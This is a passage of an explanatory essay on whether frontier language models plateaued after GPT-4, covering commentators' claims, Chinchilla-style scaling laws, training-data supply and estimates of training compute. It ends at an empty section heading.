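# Has the quality of frontier language models plateaued? Scaling, measurement and the cost of a query

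## The claim that models stopped improving after GPT-4

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a half-written program. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was clearly the strongest such model of its day. Over the next two years, a number of scientists, investors and journalists argued that its successors were hardly better and that the technology had plateaued. If they were right, a good deal of money was at risk, because AI companies were investing on the assumption that larger models with more training would continue to be better.

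### Training, use, tokens and FLOP

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and each wrong guess leads to a small correction of the weights. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. After that the weights stay fixed. Poleg's *The 50 Words That Explain AI* compares training to schooling and inference, the use of the finished model, to going to work. A company pays for training once per model, but it pays for inference every time somebody asks a question.

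Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about as long as a syllable or a short word. A model generates an answer one token at a time, running through its weights again for each, and companies usually charge by the million tokens. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to make a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* summarises. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to do that many.

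Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language models available at a given date. Their quality is how well they do the tasks people give them. Tests, users' judgements and records of what people use the models for give indirect estimates of quality, and these estimates can disagree.

### Plateau, asymptote, lull and compute window

Quality has plateaued when more compute and better methods no longer bring useful gains. An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches ever more slowly and never passes. Any percentage score has such an upper limit, because no model can answer more than 100% of the questions correctly.

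Growth can slow without approaching an upper limit. Suppose a model gains five points on some open-ended measure each time its developer multiplies the compute by ten. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so a graph of score against spending gets flatter, but the score keeps rising without limit as spending grows.

A lull in scaling is a period when quality rises little because developers add little compute. On a chart of scores by date, it looks the same as a plateau. Telling the two apart requires adding compute and measuring whether quality rises.

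The compute window is the range of compute per query that users can afford at a given date, which depends on hardware, prices and the value of the task. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) gives an expensive and a cheap example. OpenAI had just announced its o3 model's result on a set of abstract puzzles, which had probably cost more than $1,000,000 in compute. Willison, an independent software developer, doubted that many people had problems worth that much. He also calculated that Google's cheapest model could describe all 68,000 photographs in his library for $1.68. Both tasks were technically possible in December 2024, but only the second was within an ordinary user's compute window.

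### Rivals catch up and nobody pulls ahead

Bill Gates made an early, prominent version of this claim in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* reports that he acknowledged he could be wrong and knew that many good people at OpenAI disagreed with him. His standard for a major improvement was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a demanding standard because it spans two generations of model.

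*Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, published in April 2024 by the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from mathematics to law. Scores rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but barely rose for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Marcus recognized that scores near the top of a percentage scale have little room to rise, so he added a second measure, the New York Times word game Connections, on which models were still far below the 90% or more that he thought bright people could manage. Scores on Connections also rose a lot up to GPT-4 and modestly after it.

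The second measure addresses the concern about the scale, but it doesn't account for price. According to Willison, OpenAI was charging $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in December 2023 and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo. A model that scores slightly higher at a third of the price is weak evidence that progress has stopped. The comparison would be stronger evidence if GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but Marcus offered this only as a suspicion.

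His post also criticized a popular claim that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months. The study behind the claim had measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which halved roughly every eight months. Marcus was right that this is not growth in capability, but it does mean that efficiency was improving quickly even while he thought the best models had stopped getting better.

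In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's launch, Drew Breunig wrote that quality "has hit a wall, but is converging". Both open and proprietary models were approaching or matching GPT-4, while the price per million tokens had fallen from $30 for GPT-4 to $5 for GPT-4o and $0.15 for GPT-4o mini. He wondered whether this was a pause before a step change, but was inclined to think not.

This convergence could mean that every company had run into the same limit, or that they had all built models of about the same size and used their better methods to make those models cheaper. Timothy B. Lee leaned towards diminishing returns in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, but he also gave a reason to take the second explanation seriously. GPT-4 was about ten times larger than the model behind the original ChatGPT, he wrote, whereas observers widely believed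 that OpenAI's later releases were not much larger than GPT-4 and might even be smaller. If they were right, progress was flat partly because nobody was selling a much bigger model.

### Orion and Sutskever's remark

In November 2024, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's models were improving more slowly and that the company was changing its strategy in response. The report centred on OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion and later released as GPT-4.5. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the main passages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had tried it found that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks but possibly no better at coding.

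A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar problems at OpenAI's competitors, in an article NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and the cost of building and running it warranted. Two people familiar with Orion blamed its weak coding partly on a shortage of code to train on.

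These accounts came from anonymous employees, and none describes a model that failed to improve. People were disappointed by the size of the improvement because they were comparing it with the large step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took nearly three years.

The best-known source for this claim is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was among the earliest advocates of large gains from more data and compute. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), he told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling", he said, and now everyone was looking for the next thing. His early advocacy made this a striking concession, and other writers quoted it for months, though many presented it as broader than it was. Sutskever spoke only of pretraining, and he added that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever.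 He was also not a disinterested observer, since he had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, which was working on an alternative approach.

The people who contradicted him were not disinterested either. Altman posted "There is no wall". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that scaling laws were empirical regularities, not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. Platformer pointed out that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars that month. On the other side, the investor Marc Andreessen had said on a podcast that the supply of chips was growing at the same rate as before, but that intelligence was not improving to match. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, argued that this and the Orion story vindicated the warnings he had been giving since 2022.

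### Hoel's argument from search

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, published the most developed version of the claim a few days after the Reuters report, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*. Part of his evidence was his impression that no model was yet significantly smarter than the original GPT-4, and that the best deserved at most the label "GPT-4.5ish". He also pointed to MMLU scores that had hardly moved since early 2023, and suspected that developers were training towards the public tests, because private tests seemed to show less regular gains. He was inclined to blame both the shallowness of what the models had learned and the exhaustion of good training text.

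The essay stands out for its treatment of the obvious objection, OpenAI's o1, which had been released in preview in September 2024. o1 was a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. It seemed to offer a second way to improve models, by using more compute on each question. Hoel thought this would matter far less than people expected. The gains appeared mostly in mathematics and similar fields, and they grew slowly while the cost rose quickly. He saw the method as search, in which the system tries many possibilities and keeps the best, and argued that search can never take a model far beyond the intelligence that proposes and judges the candidates. To illustrate, he asked whether one Einstein or a thousand undergraduates would be more likely to make a breakthrough in physics.

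Hoel's limit holds if each round of search leaves the model's weights unchanged, because the model, like the undergraduates in his analogy, then learns nothing from what it finds. Reasoning models do not quite fit that description, because reinforcement learning changes the weights to favour the chains of steps that succeeded, and the next round begins from a better starting point. His worry about cost does not depend on the analogy and has held up better.

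At the end of 2024, Willison counted 70 models from 18 organisations above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The count suggests that models kept improving after GPT-4, but people vote for style as well as substance, so the ranking cannot settle how much smarter the newer models were. Willison also thought that people who complained of a slowdown were overlooking models' new ability to work with images, audio and video.

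### GPT-5 and Newport's revival of the question

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and it disappointed many users. In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a New Yorker article, Newport traced the disappointment to a slowdown that began after GPT-4. Pretraining had produced steadily better models until then, he wrote, but its gains faltered and companies turned to post-training to improve the models they already had. Post-training could improve coding or step-by-step reasoning, but he did not think it had produced the broad leaps of earlier generations. In a radio interview that month, NSPR's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), he went further and said that making models bigger and training them longer had "stopped working across the board".

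The curve in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling describes prediction error, which falls by less with each unit of compute added, so some flattening was forecast from the start. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, likened the curve to a hockey stick, which is misleading.

GPT-5's reception is also a poor measure of how much models have improved since GPT-4. OpenAI had released half a dozen improved models between the two, and users compared GPT-5 with the one they had been using the week before. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the summary on Newport's website, reports that more than 4,000 users signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, which reflects their attachment to that model as much as its ability. GPT-5 also came with a switch that decides which model handles each query. According to Windows Central's *Bill Gates' 2-Year Prediction* (2025), Altman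 said the switch had broken at launch and made the product seem dumber than it was.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked at the same months and judged that progress on software tasks was somewhat faster than the historical rate, though without any very large jump. Someone expecting such a jump could easily mistake this steady progress for stagnation.

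In November 2025 Sutskever, the person most quoted in support of a plateau, told an interviewer that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that an age of research had begun. Two days after publishing *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), The Decoder added his clarification that current methods would keep delivering improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

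### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims that need different evidence. The most sweeping is the ceiling claim, that quality cannot rise further no matter how much anyone spends. It can be supported only by building a model with far more compute or a better method and finding no improvement on a measure where higher scores are still possible. Orion was such an attempt, and it improved. Newport cites another, Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI pretrained with many times the compute reportedly used for GPT-4. Grok 3 did not beat its competitors by much, but those competitors were the models of early 2025. Measuring the effect of the extra compute would require comparing Grok 3 with a smaller model built by the same methods.

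The cost claim is that quality rises too slowly to justify the spending. The clearest case from 2024 is Claude 3.5 Opus, which was better than its predecessor but whose cost was still hard to justify. Across the industry, the analyst Ed Zitron told Newport that seven large technology companies had spent $560 billion on AI-related investment in eighteen months and earned about $35 billion from it. More recently, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes a long-running Stanford study published this November, in which AI "is not yet paying its way". Such figures can be accurate even while models improve quickly, because they depend on prices and competition as much as on quality.

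Another claim is that models are improving but users gain little. Judging it requires evidence from people's work, not test scores. Marcus told Newport that he heard few companies calling the models of 2025 a lot more useful than those of 2024. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) gives firmer numbers. In one survey 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function, yet generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. The article attributes this to slow reorganisation inside firms and argues that most of them are nowhere near exhausting the models they have, which is close to the opposite of saying that the models have stalled. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that gains on real tasks are much smaller than the benchmarks suggest, but it still describes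 growth, at a slower rate than forecast.

The frontier models of 2026 far exceed GPT-4, both on tests and in the length and difficulty of the work people give them, so the claim that models stopped improving after GPT-4 is no longer tenable. Even the narrower claim that they stopped getting better at predicting text looks doubtful. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures for how well the company's models predict text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models, where lower is better. The article calls the measure perplexity, but standard perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the scale must be some variant, and the figures are OpenAI's own. If they are accurate, prediction has improved more since GPT-4 than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although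 over a much longer time.

The remaining questions are why progress looked so flat to competent observers in 2023 and 2024, and whether there is a ceiling ahead. For some uses, higher quality may have stopped mattering long ago. Breunig switched several of his automated pipelines to GPT-4o mini in July 2024, at a small fraction of the price, and noticed no difference.

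## What scaling laws predict about a ceiling

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to its size and the amount of text it learned from. Researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their errors, and use it to forecast the error of models nobody has built yet. The most widely used formula includes a minimum error that no amount of compute can get below, but a limit on predicting text isn't necessarily a limit on usefulness.

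### The formula and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, or loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over the whole text. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A and B set the size of the two fractions, and α and β set how quickly the fractions shrink as N and D grow.

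A/N^α is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the error from training it on too little text. E is the error that would remain if both the model and the text were infinite. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, or how unpredictable the text itself is. If a sentence begins "My sister lives in", even a perfect reader can't be sure which city comes next.

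So E is a true asymptote, but its value depends on the text and the scoring method. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the floor as the uncertainty that remains given what the model can see. A larger model doesn't lower it, but more context can lower part of it, since a reader who has seen the sister's letters may know the city. E also doesn't directly measure usefulness. A model at the floor would predict the proofs and computer programs in its text as well as anything could, but the formula doesn't predict how much people could do with such a model, or how much it would improve from training on something other than text prediction.

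### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training compute C is roughly 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to learn from less text. If a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the text by 1%, the size term falls by about α% of itself and the data term rises by about β% of itself. The best split is where these changes cancel out:

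α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best split the two terms are therefore always in the same proportion, and they must shrink at the same rate as compute grows. Call that rate C^−γ. For the size term to shrink this fast, N has to grow as C^(γ/α), and for the data term D has to grow as C^(γ/β). Since N times D grows in proportion to C, the two powers add up to 1, which gives

γ = αβ/(α + β)

The published exponents are 0.34 and 0.28, so γ is about 0.15. Ten times the compute therefore leaves 70% of the error above E, and a hundred times leaves about 49%.

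These coefficients were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours in a chart in the original paper, and fitting them gave different results. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors later confirmed that the errors came from a setting that made the fitting program stop too early. The corrected exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, γ rises to about 0.18, and E rises from 1.69 to 1.82.

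The table applies both fits to 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget used to train DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result. It uses the unrounded coefficients for the original fit.

| Training compute | Error above E, original fit | Total error, original fit | Error above E, corrected fit | Total error, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.225 | 1.918 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
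| 10 times as much | 0.158 | 1.851 | 0.104 | 1.922 |
| 100 times as much | 0.110 | 1.804 | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Under the corrected fit, each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the error above E (34% instead of 30%), but there is less of that error to remove. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute, compared with 88 times under the original fit. Under either fit, the first tenfold increase lowers total error by only about 3%, so a chart of total error looks almost flat even when training is going exactly as forecast.

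### Why steady progress looks flat

Plotting the results against money makes the curve look even flatter. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and buys more, one unit at a time. Under the original fit, the first extra unit removes about 10% of the starting error above E. The eleventh costs the same but removes about 1%, because it is a much smaller proportional increase in compute. The same fit applies throughout.

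A chart of error by year will also flatten if spending stops rising, even though the scaling law still holds. Vladimir Nesov estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the compute of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, mostly because companies were spending more. Cheaper chips alone would give a factor of about 1.4. A tenfold increase takes 22 months at the faster rate and almost seven years at the slower one. Nesov expects budgets to level off around 2028 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. If they do, the chart will bend sharply. Better methods would soften this lull in scaling, because they raise effective compute without extra spending.

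According to a comment under Nesov's essay, models keep improving even after reading trillions of words because text contains an enormous number of rare facts and patterns, and a model learns the common ones first. I think this is the standard explanation in the field.

 

Each increase in training data supplies enough examples for a model to learn somewhat rarer skills. Rare material contributes little to the average error, so a model can completely master an unusual skill while that average falls only slightly.

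### How well anyone knows where the floor is

The floor is much less certain than a figure like 1.82 suggests. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other coefficients that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest run in each set, the compute needed to reach the same error differed between fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes all the runs in the original data well together, but that its forecasts get worse the further they reach beyond the runs used to fit it.

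The floor is hard to estimate partly because changing its assumed value can be offset by changing the exponents. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that assuming a lower floor reduces every fitted exponent. The same measurements can therefore be consistent with a nearby floor that models approach quickly or a distant one that they approach slowly. The paper states that its floor is an assumption that results at finite scale can't confirm.

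The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a rival formula, Farseer, whose floor comes out near zero. The paper argues that this is reasonable because almost every long passage in the training set is unique and so has only one continuation there. This argument seems weak, because a passage that occurs once could still have continued differently. Direct estimates of the entropy of language don't settle where the floor is either, because they converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

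One recent estimate puts current models close to the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The best open model in the comparison, Kimi K2, scored 0.638, about 8% higher. But the test used contexts of only 512 bytes, less than a hundred words, and models predict text better when they see more of a document.

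The rate of improvement is better established than the floor. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text and got a floor of 1.87, but its exponents imply that ten times the compute removes 33% of the remaining error, almost the same as in the corrected fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the original advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. So the formula gives a decent estimate of the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute, but not of where improvement ends.

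### From prediction error to task scores

Scores on tasks people use models for, such as writing programs and answering questions, don't rise steadily as prediction error falls. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes the common approach of fitting an S-curve to each test. On a test with four choices per question, a weak model scores about 25% by guessing. Its prediction error can fall a long way before its score rises. The score then climbs quickly and levels off near the maximum, so the same reduction in error can add twenty points or none.

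A model's success rate on tasks with many steps can almost jump. If a task needs twenty correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A user who needs a reliable result would see one generation of model fail at the task and the next one manage it.

Task scores are often less regular than even the S-curve implies. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which scores fall before they rise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*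 (2026) criticises the S-curve method for assuming that a single average error is enough to predict performance on every task.

Prediction error tracks capability most closely when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work showing that the relationship then holds across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. When the data changes, two models with the same error can differ a lot on tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that in machine translation, error can keep falling while the translations get worse. A flat test score is therefore weak evidence that prediction has stopped improving, and falling error doesn't guarantee that a model is getting better at a given task.

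### The argument that cheap models will catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use the formula to argue that diminishing returns will bring "meek" models, built or run on small budgets, close to the best models, even if the leading companies keep increasing their spending exponentially.

Their model compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.6 each year. Each year, both get 1.4 times as much compute per dollar from cheaper hardware, and better methods multiply their effective compute by 2.8. For both, error above the floor falls as C^−0.155, where C is effective compute. With these numbers, the gap in error between them starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after three years, and then shrinks to 0.09 after ten and about 0.01 after twenty, as the leader nears the floor.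 By the tenth year the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other developer.

The argument depends mainly on shared progress, because without cheaper hardware and better methods the small developer's error would never fall and the gap would only widen. It therefore assumes that good methods reach everybody, which is doubtful when the leading companies keep theirs secret.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Based on falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget per token buys an effectively nine times larger model each year. A compute-optimal model that is ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training compute, so the quality available to a user on that budget rises very quickly until it matches the best model on sale.

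The paper's evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best. This fits the prediction, but scores on any percentage test get closer together near the top. For models of a fixed size, used as a rough stand-in for training budget, the data was inconclusive, and the gap with the best models looked constant or even growing.

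Even a small gap in error may matter. The paper calculates how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts text better. For the gaps above, its formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. A human reader would need far more, but a difference that an ideal observer can detect within a page or so of text isn't obviously negligible. A slight edge can also decide who wins a competition, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in average error could hide a large difference in ability, for example in arithmetic, which makes up a very small part of most text.

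The most serious limitation is that the argument assumes both models learn from the same fixed distribution of text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion still holds in that case. Because reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning, I think the argument describes pretraining well but is a much weaker forecast for frontier models as a whole.

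### The supply of text

The Stanford study that Constantin covered reports that scaling is hitting limits. In the formula, the curve can flatten early only if the amount of training data, D, stops growing. If a developer runs out of text and uses all further compute to make the model larger, the data term stays constant and the error can't fall below E plus that term. With the corrected fit, the error above E at Gopher's budget is 0.157, of which 0.077 comes from limited data and would remain however large the model became.

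Estimates of the supply of training text vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and says that training sets are approaching this limit. Yet Nesov notes that two models from 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens, so developers must already be using lower-quality, repeated, private or synthetic text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens were usable, after allowing for quality and repetition, and projected that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032, or sooner with heavy overtraining.

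Demand for training text may grow faster than the original law implies. Many models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which saves compute but requires more text per active parameter. Nesov calculates that a very sparse model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, and one trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, and up to fifteen times with some benefit. Repetition would provide nearly enough text for the smaller model but too little for the larger one. Commenters on his essay objected that the experiments on repetition used less than a trillion tokens, and that a much larger collection may already repeat the same ideas in different words.

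Better methods can lower the second floor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how low the error can go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. It combines stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. At 200 million tokens of text, this combination matched the baseline with 5.17 times less data. The paper's scaling laws predict that the gain persists with more text, but applying them to the tens of trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model is a very long extrapolation.

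Developers can also train on video, which could add 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although a token of video may not teach a model as much about language or reasoning as a token of text. They can also use synthetic text, which works well when a computer can check it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of generating mathematics problems and keeping only those with verified answers. A business strategy or a short story is much harder to check. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns that repeated training on unconstrained synthetic text gradually removes the rare parts of the distribution, where much of the remaining improvement lies. It recommends basing synthetic text on real documents. A shortage of text is therefore a plausible cause of slower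 progress in pretraining, but it would affect mathematics and programming least.

### What the next tenfold increase would show

Suppose a developer now raises training compute tenfold and keeps the same methods and type of data. If recent progress was slow because of a lull, the error above E should fall by about a third, in line with a forecast from the developer's smaller models. Scores should also rise on tests that are not too hard for the old model and on which it does not already score close to the maximum.

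If models reached a ceiling on prediction, their error would be well above the scaling-law forecast, and more compute would barely reduce it. Usefulness could also reach a ceiling while the error kept falling as forecast. In that case, people would find the new model no better at difficult tasks that still leave room for improvement.

A shortage of text would be harder to spot. With the corrected fit and no new text, the first tenfold increase from Gopher's compute budget still removes 28% of the error above E, compared with 34% when data grows too. Equally good fits can disagree so much that this difference would not be strong evidence of a shortage. The second tenfold increase removes only 18% of the remaining error above E, which would make the shortage much easier to see.

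## How much scaling was tried after GPT-4

If quality had reached a ceiling, a much larger training run would not improve it. But for most of the time that people were complaining of a plateau, no model from such a run was on sale. OpenAI used about 67 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, whereas one informed guess in late 2024 was that no model on sale had used more than about five times GPT-4's compute. Larger runs came in 2025 and 2026, so those years provide a much better test of the plateau claim than 2023 and 2024.

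### Estimates of training compute

Developers of closed models have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it, which is easy when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Based on rumours about hardware, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips ran for three months and spent 40% of their capacity on useful work, they did about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The number of chips, the duration and the 40% are all uncertain, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

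Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, sometimes has so little information about a model that it estimates training compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such estimates can't be used to test whether more compute improves quality, because they already assume that it does.

The table omits such estimates where the method is known. For GPT-5, it relies on Epoch's estimates as cited in early 2026 by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute.

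| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Calculated from OpenAI's published figures |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Nesov, from rumours about hardware |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25, or as much as 2 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, low precision; Nesov |
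| Largest models on sale in late 2024 | | 6 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^26 | Nesov, in 2024 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Over 1 × 10^26, perhaps 3 to 6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI; Nesov |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, low precision; Nesov |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, as Ord reported it |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.6 to 3 × 10^26 | Nesov, from chip supply |
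| Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov, an informal guess |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None published | |

The estimates for OpenAI's models disagree most. Nesov's latest figure for GPT-4o is about five times Epoch's, because he assumes three months of training on 32,000 H100 chips running at 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed. He also thinks OpenAI overtrained the model, so it was only about as good as a compute-optimal model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap is even wider for GPT-4.5. Ord, also citing Epoch, put that model's training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Epoch appears to have published more than one figure for it.

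Marcus based part of his April 2024 case for diminishing returns on the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. If Epoch's rough estimates are right, OpenAI trained the two models with almost the same compute, so the comparison is not evidence about scaling.

Neither Epoch AI nor the developers of 2026's closed frontier models appear to have published a training compute figure in FLOP for any of those models, and in September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI has described only the hardware it used for GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company called Astra's training its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Under the assumptions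 Nesov uses for other models (three months, 40% utilisation, 8-bit precision), 100,000 of these chips would do about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. This isn't an estimate for Astra, because OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted.

Runs of that size were feasible. In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Three months at that rate comes to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which happens to equal Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

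### Wyeth, Nesov and the missing experiment

In late 2024, Cole Wyeth, a researcher in AI theory, argued in an online discussion that language models were plateauing and might have plateaued a year earlier. He had meant to wait for OpenAI's next larger model before saying so, but it was taking so long that he had begun to treat the delay as evidence.

Wyeth gave less weight to rising benchmark scores than to his own experience, because developers optimize for the tests and some of the questions leak into the training data. Models could introduce him to an unfamiliar software library or spot a simple bug. For a year or two he had been able to predict what they would help with, and the list had not grown much. Another participant wrote that, over the past year, models had gone from making him 5 to 10% more productive as a programmer to making him 30 to 100% more productive, depending on the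 task.

Nesov partly agreed with Wyeth. He thought models had not been getting much smarter for a while, and that the tests didn't capture this well. But he pointed out that the compute used to train them had grown only three to five times in two years, from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to perhaps 10^26, so scaling further was largely untested. The upper figure was a guess. It assumed three months of training on 30,000 H100s, at a cost of about $140 million, and no rumour linked any particular model to a run that large. The largest amount used for any model on sale might have been 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies had only just started training on clusters of 100,000 H100s, which he expected to increase compute another three to five times.

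This reply undermines Wyeth's inference from the delay, since an unfinished model can't have disappointed anyone. But it doesn't show that the larger model would be good, and it doesn't answer Wyeth's complaint about usefulness, because a model still in training doesn't help programmers.

### How much improvement to expect from so little compute

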